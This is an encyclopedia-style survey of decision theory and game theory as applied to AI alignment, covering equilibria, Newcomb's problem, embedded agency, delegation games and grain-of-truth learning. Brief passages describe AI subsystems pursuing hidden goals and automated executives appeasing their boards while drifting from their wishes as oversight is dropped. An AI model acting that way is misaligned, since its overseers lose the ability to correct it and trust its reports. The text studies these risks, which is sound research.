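# Multi-agent rationality: extending single-agent decision theory for AI alignment

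## The lone expected-utility maximiser and the basic tools of game theory

Multi-agent rationality is the study of how an agent should choose when other agents are also choosing and may be predicting what it will do. It draws on decision theory, which economists and philosophers built around a single agent, and on game theory, which covers how several agents should respond to one another. In both fields, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on beliefs and goals, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The subject matters for AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, because alignment researchers inherited the single-agent model and now have to reason about systems that interact with one another.

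### One agent and a fixed environment

The standard model of a rational agent is the expected-utility maximiser. Its beliefs take the form of a probability P(s) for each state s that the world might be in, and its goals take the form of a utility u, a number attached to each outcome. If o(a, s) is the outcome of action a in state s, the expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(o(a, s)),

and the agent picks an action for which this weighted average is highest. Take a walker who values a dry stroll without an umbrella at 10, a soaking at 0, and a stroll with an umbrella at 6 whatever the weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 7 when the chance of rain is 30 per cent and of 5 when it is 50 per cent. The walker should carry it once the chance passes 40 per cent.

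John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique up to its zero point and unit. The independence axiom requires that an agent that likes B at least as much as A should like a gamble between B and a third option C at least as much as the same gamble with A in place of B.

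Lotteries also provide a way to measure an agent's utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, the method gives no way to compare one agent's 3/4 with another's.

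According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to pursue given ends, though it faces challenges from infinite values, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will conform to it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that engineers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any single utility function.

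Even someone who accepts every axiom faces another difficulty, which lies in the term P(s). In the formula above, the probability of a state does not depend on the action. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the best-known account of choice without given probabilities, defined states as features of the world that the agent cannot control. Rain fits that definition, since the walker's umbrella has no effect on whether it rains.

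Savage's framework fits less well when the probability of a state depends on the act. If a smoker treats "I live to eighty" as a state, smoking makes that state less likely, and the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms, loses its plausibility. The remedy is to describe the states differently, for instance as the smoker's physiological propensity to react to tobacco, which existed before the choice. This is harder when the environment contains another reasoner. A rival bidder's offer may rest on a forecast of the agent's own offer, so a description of the rival complete enough to serve as a state would have to include the rival's model of the agent writing the description.

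### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory starts from the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The most familiar example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question two prisoners separately and each must either keep silent (cooperate with the other prisoner) or confess (defect). In the table, Row's payoff comes first and Column's second.

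| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are utilities, so they already include everything a player cares about, which may include the other player's welfare. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 3 is the temptation, 2 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. In a single round, only the order of the payoffs matters.

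A *best response* is an action that does at least as well as any other, given what the other players do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is Row's best response either way, which makes it a dominant action. The game is symmetric, so defection is also dominant for Column.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Mutual defection is the only one here, because in every other cell a player who cooperates would gain a point by switching to defection. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the concept and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise (a randomised choice is called a mixed strategy). The proof matches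 each combination of strategies with the set of combinations in which everybody best-responds to it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set. Nash also observed that all equilibria of a two-player game of pure conflict are worth the same to a given player, but that this may not hold in other games.

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, since mutual cooperation gives both players 2 instead of 1. The other three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, including the two in which only one player defects. For example, moving from (3, 0) to (2, 2) lowers Row's payoff by a point. Individually rational players therefore end up at the only outcome that both would agree to leave.

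The *maximin payoff* is the most that a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Cooperating guarantees Row only 0, while defecting guarantees 1. Randomising does no better than defecting, because if Row cooperates with probability p, its expected payoff against a defector is 1 − p. The maximin payoff is therefore 1, which is also the equilibrium payoff, so each player gets no more in equilibrium than it could have guaranteed itself.

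Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, attaches two conditions to the conclusion that players should defect: they meet only once, and they are opaque to each other, meaning that neither can inspect how the other decides. People are usually at least partly opaque to each other, but programs need not be.

### Correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently, but they can sometimes do better by tying their choices to a common signal. Roth's lecture notes *NETS 412* (2017) illustrate this with two drivers at a crossing. If both stop, each gets 0. If one goes and the other stops, the one who goes gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −100. The game has two equilibria in which one driver always goes and the other always stops, and a third in which each stops with probability 100/101. In the third, each driver's average payoff is 0 and they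 crash about once in ten thousand encounters.

The drivers do better with a traffic light that shows green to one of them and red to the other, with even odds. A driver who sees red knows that the other sees green, so going would mean a crash. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so going earns 1 instead of 0. Both therefore do best to obey the light, which prevents crashes and gives each an expected payoff of 0.5. The drivers could not produce this pattern by flipping coins independently.

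A *correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution over combinations of actions in which no player gains by departing from the action drawn for it. In symbols, for every player i, every action aᵢ that the device may recommend to i, and every alternative b,

E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | aᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) | aᵢ],

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everybody else. The condition "| aᵢ" matters: a player sees its own recommendation and infers from it what it can about the others'. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies as the special case in which the draws are independent and the recommendation carries no news.

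The signals can be private, which can help the players. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, considers a game of chicken. If both players yield, each gets 6. If one dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, they get nothing. A device picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, with equal probability, and tells each player only its own move. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so it expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring, and it obeys. A player told to dare knows that the other is yielding, so it also obeys. Each player's expected payoff is 5, and no lottery over the game's Nash equilibria gives both players that much.

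In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, just as it is the only Nash equilibrium. A player advised to cooperate gains a point by defecting, whatever it infers about the other player's advice.

Aumann's larger purpose was to explain why anyone should expect players to be in equilibrium at all. Row plays its part only if it believes that Column will play the matching part, and Column's reason for doing so is its belief about Row. He called this circular argument "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". His alternative starts from the single agent maximising its expected utility. He assumed that a state of the world specifies everything, including every player's action, and that all players start from the same prior probabilities over those states and differ only in what they have since learned. If each player maximises its expected utility in every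 state, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium.

The proof takes a few lines and depends almost entirely on the assumption of a common prior. With that assumption, a player can treat the other players as one more source of uncertainty, like the weather. However, Aumann takes the prior as given, and how separately built agents would come to share one is another problem.

### Repeated games and the folk theorem

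Cooperation becomes possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose they play forever and each weights the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, where a δ near 1 describes a patient player. Let both follow the rule "cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever". Following the rule earns an average of 2 per round. Defecting earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. The rule is therefore a best response to itself when δ is at least 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, report the same threshold for their own version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when δ is lower.

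The folk theorem generalises the calculation. A combination of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by some mixture of outcomes, and individually rational if it gives every player more than its reservation value, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. (With two players who may randomise, the reservation value equals the maximin payoff, so here it is 1.) The theorem states that every feasible and individually rational combination is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, if the players are patient enough. In the proof, everyone follows a plan that yields the desired payoffs, and if a player departs from it, the others hold that player to its reservation value forever. A sufficiently patient player would lose more from this punishment than it could gain in the round when it departs.

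The theorem permits so many outcomes because the threat of punishment can sustain a plan regardless of its merits. Consider a cycle of three rounds in which both players cooperate twice and then Row defects while Column cooperates. Row averages 7/3 and Column 4/3. Column would prefer the even split, but 4/3 is better than the 1 it would get under punishment, so a patient Column goes along. The reverse arrangement, which favours Column, is also an equilibrium, and so is permanent defection. Rasmusen (1992) describes the theorem in similarly broad terms, as showing that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. The theorem explains how cooperation could last between self-interested players, but it gives no reason to predict that it will.

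The result has two qualifications. The first is that the threat of punishment must be credible. Punishing a deviator for ever may also hurt the punishers, who would then prefer not to carry out the threat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. For other games, Fudenberg and Maskin construct punishments that players want to carry out. Their construction always works for two players, but for more than two it needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward the punishers.

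The horizon also matters. If both players know which round is the last, they defect in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But a small probability that the opponent is "irrational" in some suitable way can undo this argument. Fudenberg and Maskin show that they can approximate any individually rational payoffs in a long finite game by varying the type of irrationality, while keeping its probability arbitrarily small. The outcomes that patient players can sustain therefore depend on fine details of what they believe about each other.

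### Newcomb's problem

In all these games, a player considering a change of action holds the other players' current choices fixed. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, challenges this assumption. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it foresaw the agent taking only that box, and nothing if it foresaw the agent taking both. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by what it is evidence for, so it replaces P(s) in the expected-utility formula with P(s | a), the probability of the state conditional on the action. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected value is then 990,000 dollars for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, and taking one box has the higher expected value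 for any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it causes, and uses the probability that the state would obtain if the agent were to act that way. Because the million is already in the box or not, this probability is the same for both actions, so taking both boxes is worth exactly a thousand dollars more, whatever the probability is.

The argument for taking only one box in Newcomb's problem is that people who do so end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who wins a million would have had a thousand more by taking both boxes. Some add that an agent who foresees the problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor responds to dispositions, but that the act itself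 is still irrational. The problem is less exotic than it looks, because other cases share its structure. A medical condition may cause both a symptom and a tempting behaviour, for example, or two copies of one agent may face each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyday examples have not settled the dispute, and Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle it.

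## Why alignment research turned from one agent to many

Alignment researchers took up Newcomb's problem and similar problems because they can arise in practice with software. Anyone can copy a program, and one program can predict another by running it. But at first the researchers wanted to understand a single machine.

### From an idealised reasoner to an embedded one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a technical agenda at the end of 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers on subjects such as idealised decision theory and corrigibility (an agent's readiness to let people correct it). In the agenda itself, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask three questions about a single agent: how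 to build it to reliably pursue the goals its designers give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that it helps its programmers improve its design.

Soares and Fallenstein argued for studying an idealised agent by analogy with chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the position never determines the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible games. No computer could build the full tree, but his description gave later programmers the concepts they needed to design practical shortcuts and explain why they worked. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence. They limited their agenda to problems that people could not safely leave to AI systems, a criterion that matters in the later dispute about cooperation.

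Five years later, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argued in *Embedded Agency* that the usual idealisation wrongly places the agent outside its environment. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. His mind can hold every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, is separate from its environment in the same way. It considers every computable environment, gives an environment weight 2^−ℓ if a program of ℓ bits describes it, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

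Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world that she is trying to improve. She has no fixed boundary through which she acts and observes, the world is too large for her to model in detail, she can change herself, and she consists of the same materials as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant divide her difficulties into four overlapping subproblems:

- *Decision theory* asks what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world.
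- *Embedded world-models* are models small enough to fit inside the agent.
- *Robust delegation* concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor and needs it to keep the original goals.
- *Subsystem alignment* concerns an agent whose parts may work against it.

Nearly every problem an embedded agent faces can involve other agents. A world larger than the agent may contain copies of it. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether one of them should choose as though it controlled both. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a subordinate process that only tries to make money, and the subordinate may then propose plans that would make money by destroying the world. An agent can also create such a conflict by accident, when it searches a large space of possible programs and finds one that pursues a goal of its own. An embedded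 agent also cannot include the true world among its hypotheses, so many of the standard guarantees for Bayesian learning don't apply to it. When agents predict one another, this is called the "grain of truth" problem.

Self-knowledge alone can make an agent's expected utility undefined. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If it is certain that it will not take the ten, it assigns that action a probability of zero, so calculating the expected utility conditional on taking the ten requires dividing zero by zero.

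An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x greater than y. It takes the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise. One such statement is "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If this were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. An agent that cannot work out what would happen if it acted differently also cannot work out how others would respond.

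### Agendas for many agents

In 2020, two research agendas shifted the focus from a single agent in its world to the relations between agents. The Effective Altruism Foundation published one on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems. Its section on foundations covers what limited computing power implies for rational choice, and how an agent should treat a non-causal link between its own decision and another agent's. It also covers commitment, where an agent may want to bind itself to a policy so that others cannot exploit it, but hesitate because it suspects its model of the world is wrong. The foundation's researchers conceded that their formal tools might be of limited use for the machine-learning systems companies build.

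The other agenda came from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Critch had been a research fellow at MIRI. ARCHES sorts research by the number of people delegating and the number of AI systems they delegate to. In single/single delegation, one person or organisation relies on one system. In single/multi delegation, one person relies on several systems, as when a firm runs a fleet of software agents. In multi/single delegation, several people share a system and may want different things from it. In multi/multi delegation, several people rely on several systems. For each case, Critch and Krueger asked how people could comprehend, instruct and control the systems. Twelve of their 29 research directions fall under single/single delegation and four under multi/multi. They questioned whether the single/single case was an adequate model,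 but did not rank the directions.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, proposed a game theory for highly advanced AI agents. Their example of harmful interaction is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major role. They doubt that repeated play is enough to secure cooperation, because the folk theorem allows many equilibria, countries fight a nuclear war only once, and cooperation may be brittle. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, players on a social network hear about one another's defections, and a gradual change in the parameters can suddenly shrink the largest group able to sustain cooperation from everybody to nobody. Conitzer and Oesterheld therefore consider forms of cooperation that suit software better than people, such as cooperation between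 copies and between programs that read each other's code.

MIRI was by then moving away from this research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI named public communication and policy change as its new top priority. It had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave to continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic" that such work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI still praised the team for tackling a crucial problem.

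Work on the subject continued elsewhere on a small scale. Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of about ten people work on it full time. The rationale it gives is that strategic AI agents may first emerge among many others rather than alone. The first work it lists is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and 43 co-authors, including Conitzer and Oesterheld. It also lists experiments with groups of language models.

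### How aligned agents can fail their users

The central argument for these agendas runs as follows:

1. Many people and organisations will each hand decisions to an AI system of their own, and these systems will affect one another.
2. A system aligned with its user pursues that user's interests, and the interests of different users differ at least slightly.
3. Each system does what is best for its user, taking the behaviour of the other systems as given.
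4. In some games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who choose in this way reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another outcome they could have reached.
5. Every system can therefore be aligned with its user while together they produce an outcome that all the users would reject.

The claim about games can be proved, but whether it applies depends on capable systems continuing to take each other's behaviour as given. Most of the dispute is about whether they would.

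Conitzer and Oesterheld show that a small conflict of interest can do a lot of harm, using an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its quality q is the lower of the two numbers. Humanity is not a player and cares only about q. Each agent's utility is q plus a bonus, which is 4 if its own quality is lower than the other's, 2 if the two are equal and 0 if its own is higher.

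| Both agents choose | Each gets | One switches to | It then gets | The other then gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | nothing lower | – | – |

Undercutting the other agent by one step lowers q by 1 and raises the bonus by 2, for a net gain of 1. This is true at every level above 0, so in the only equilibrium both agents choose 0. Each then gets 2 instead of 9, and humanity gets a quality of 0 instead of 7. The agents would reach this equilibrium even without expecting it in advance, because 0 is the only choice left once each assumes that the other is rational, that the other assumes the same, and so on. Common learning algorithms that use only the learner's own utility would also converge on it.

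A bonus of 4 is large on a scale that ends at 7, but the argument works just as well if quality runs from 0 to 1,000 and the bonus stays at 4. Each agent's utility is then always within 4 points of humanity's, and both agents still choose 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld also interpret the game as one where each agent is perfectly aligned with its own part of humanity, and the two parts have slightly different objectives.

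Removing the bonus would help but would not guarantee a good result. If both agents cared only about q, every pair of equal qualities would be an equilibrium, since neither agent could raise the lower number alone. The agents could settle on 7 but could also get stuck at 3.

### Control and cooperation in delegation games

When people get a poor result from their AI systems, the systems may have served them badly or may have cooperated badly with one another. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proposed a way to distinguish these two problems. In a delegation game, each person (a principal) leaves all decisions to their own agent. The agents' actions determine separate payoffs for the agents and the principals. Each group's welfare is its average payoff.

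In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a seafront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the seafront road, but congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the seafront road. The passengers' preferences may differ from the cars'. In their terms, a failure between a passenger and a car is a problem of control, and a failure between the cars is a problem of cooperation. Either may be a failure of alignment, meaning what the agents want, or of capability, meaning how well they pursue it.

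| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | A car takes the autobahn although its passenger prefers the sea view | A car takes the wrong road because it miscalculates |
| **Cooperation** | Each car wants the autobahn to itself | The cars cannot plan or communicate well enough to avoid congestion |

Each of the four has a measure. *Individual alignment* compares the utility functions of an agent and its principal after rescaling both to a common zero and unit. It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. *Individual capability* is where the agent's payoff falls between the worst and the best it could have obtained, given what the others did. *Collective alignment* measures how close the agents' preferences are to their joint welfare. *Collective capability* is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best achievable outcome that the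 agents close. In the car example, the autobahn is each car's best response whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both take it and get 3 each. If they split up, they get 6 and 2, an average of 4. Their collective capability is therefore 1 if they split up and 0 if both take the autobahn, even though each is then optimising faultlessly.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can have perfect control of their agents and still fail almost completely. For example, take a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and never makes a mistake, both defect and each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. They also construct a family of games in which the agents' preferences become almost identical as the number of actions grows, while the loss approaches the largest possible. The service-quality game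 follows the same pattern.

Their main theorem limits how far the principals' welfare can fall below its maximum:

shortfall ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term is the loss from misalignment between principals and their agents. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, mᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences. The factor r converts the agents' utility into the principals'. Inside the brackets, w₀ is the agents' welfare in the worst equilibrium if they make no mistakes and w_ε is the corresponding welfare if they do, so w₀ − w_ε is the loss from individual incompetence. The last part of the bracket is the loss from poor cooperation, where CC is collective capability and w* is the highest welfare the agents can achieve.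 Collective alignment appears in a separate bound, on the gap between the best achievable outcome and an ideal in which everyone gets their favourite. For the cars, the ideal is 6 and the best achievable average is 4.

The remainder R disappears if the ratio between each agent's utility scale and its principal's is the same for every pair. Otherwise, agents that maximise their own total welfare may favour some people over others. Perfect scores for control and collective capability guarantee the principals only a Pareto-optimal outcome, and how much weight each person should get is still an open question.

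The paper also tests the measures on randomly generated games. In the example it presents, one measure varies while the others stay at 0.9, with 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals' welfare rose with all four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Capability was also much harder to estimate from behaviour, because an observer may never see the outcomes that more capable agents would have reached. The tests give little evidence of how large each problem is in deployed AI systems.

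### Whether aligned agents could solve cooperation themselves

Even if cooperation is a separate problem, it may not need separate research. The dispute over this developed around *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). In its main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and replace their human workers. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually industry uses up resources that humans need and machines do not. The outcome is the same in a second version, where engineering is automated before management, and in a third, where the banks automate too.

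Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. It doesn't matter who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. In the company stories, competitive pressure keeps the process on course. Critch therefore wants to reduce that pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting, as well as give each system strong preferences against humans being marginalised.

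Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, replied that the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, since they do not serve their owners. She accepted that AI systems aligned with different users might interact inefficiently. But people who had solved single/single alignment, the problem of aligning one system with one user, could ask their AI systems to design cooperative successors. The systems would also have reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same. Cooperation might then reduce to single/single alignment, which would make it, in the 2014 agenda's terms, a problem that people could safely leave to machines.

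Other critics strengthened the case. They argued that an aligned chief executive would warn its board about where competition was leading and propose an agreement with rival companies. Governments with aligned advisers would learn that they faced extinction, and the few governments that mattered would have both the power and the motive to prevent it. Concern for human welfare would also not be a severe competitive disadvantage. If an investor saved 95 per cent of its income while everyone else saved 99 per cent, the economy could grow ten-thousandfold before the investor lost half its share.

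Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can weaken it. For example, a company's board may at first hold regular meetings to correct its automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels them to keep up with rivals that have done the same. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may get in the way. He also argued that systems with simple goals, such as expanding production, may cooperate with each other more easily than systems that have to protect complicated human values. Companies already have a commercial reason to make their products do what customers want, so he thought an additional researcher could contribute more by working on bargaining between companies or countries.

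His critics replied that a system which keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to use the word "misalignment", but it is also about timing. Kosoy's argument works best if AI systems become good at bargaining before anyone gives them decisions that are hard to reverse. A defender of Critch's position pointed out that leaders might see a system excel at other tasks and wrongly assume it was also good at managing conflict. Two well-meaning military systems could then make threats that commit both sides to a war.

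In the service-quality game, even an agent that understands the game perfectly chooses 0 unless it can make its choice depend on the other agent's. Aligned agents might well invent a way to do this, but their owners would have to permit it, and each side would need to be able to check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

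## Bayesian agents that must predict one another

Suppose Alice's best action depends on what Bob will do, so she must predict his choice. Bob also chooses by predicting Alice, so her model of him must include his model of her, which includes his model of her model of him, and so on. Game theory usually stops this regress by assuming that the players are already in a Nash equilibrium. A Bayesian agent instead starts with a prior over the ways the others might behave and updates it as it watches them. It is not obvious that this works when the others are learning about the agent at the same time.

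The regress is easiest to see in matching pennies, a game in which Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the pennies match, and Bob wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each knows the other's source code. If Alice is going to show heads and Bob can predict this, he shows tails. But if Alice can predict that, she shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that she shows heads. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and neither ever finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether an ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't help, because it makes ordinary programs predictable but not programs that consult the oracle.

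### Learning from a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who cannot read each other's code and have to learn from experience. The players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see every past action. Each has beliefs about the others' strategies, where a strategy specifies what a player will do after every possible history. These beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's beliefs meet this condition and each player maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, then the players learn to predict each other and come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

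A small prior probability on the true strategy is enough. If a Bayesian player gives that strategy prior probability w, the player's overall forecast gives every sequence of moves at least w times its true probability. The expected total error of the forecast, measured in log probability, therefore never exceeds ln(1/w), however long the game lasts, so large errors must become rare.

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let g_t be the strategy "cooperate until round t or until somebody defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever", and let g_∞ be the version that never defects first. Each player believes that the other is using one of these strategies. Once somebody has defected, all of these strategies defect forever, so the best response is to defect as well.

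Before that point, a player only has to decide when to defect first. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier table, a patient player that is sure its opponent will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, where it earns 3 instead of 2. Starting in round 8 would earn it 3 and then 1, which is worse than 2 and then 3. Its best response is therefore g_9, another strategy on the list. For any prior over the list, the best response is also on the list, so two such players always have a grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or, from some round on, both defect forever.

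Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After a round of mutual defection, a patient player who thinks its opponent may be playing tit-for-tat may want to cooperate once to restore cooperation. Neither tit-for-tat nor any g_t ever does this, so the player's best response is no longer on the list.

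Extending the list to all computable strategies fails for a more general reason. Suppose a computable learner could learn to predict every computable opponent. An opponent could then run the learner's program, find the action to which the learner assigns the higher probability, and take the other one. This opponent would be computable, but the learner would never learn to predict it. A learner that can predict all computable opponents is therefore not computable itself, so two such learners are not among each other's hypotheses, and neither are two AIXI agents.

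*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains why other simple choices of strategy set are no better. The set of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability. A set that contains only one Nash equilibrium strategy for each player meets the condition but leaves the players nothing to learn. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which member of the class they face.

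### Proofs that learning must fail

For some years, published results suggested that no such class existed. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition, each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

In matching pennies, for example, suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. After each round, the players update their estimates, and each almost always finds one side of the penny slightly better and shows it with certainty. Each player's actual probability of showing heads therefore switches between 0 and 1, while the other player still assumes it is constant.

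Nachbar (2003) generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, showing that in a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy three conditions at once. *Learnability* requires that players can learn to predict any strategy in some set, and *consistency* requires that the set contains a best or nearly best response for each player. The third condition, diversity, requires that the set also contains simple variants of its strategies, such as those produced by swapping the names of two actions. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replied that learnability is too strong a condition, because players only need to learn to predict optimal play. With this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games.

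Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, made no assumptions about the players' priors or how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. Consider players who care only about the current round. If both choose a side for certain and both foresee it, the one who is about to lose will switch. They can therefore both predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when it is exactly indifferent. If Bob expects heads from Alice with probability 0.127, his utilities for the four outcomes must satisfy

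0.127 × u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy milk shake).

By any given round, Bob could have seen only finitely many histories, so he could have formed only finitely many different forecasts. If nature draws his utilities from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations exactly is zero, so at least one player predicts badly in every round.

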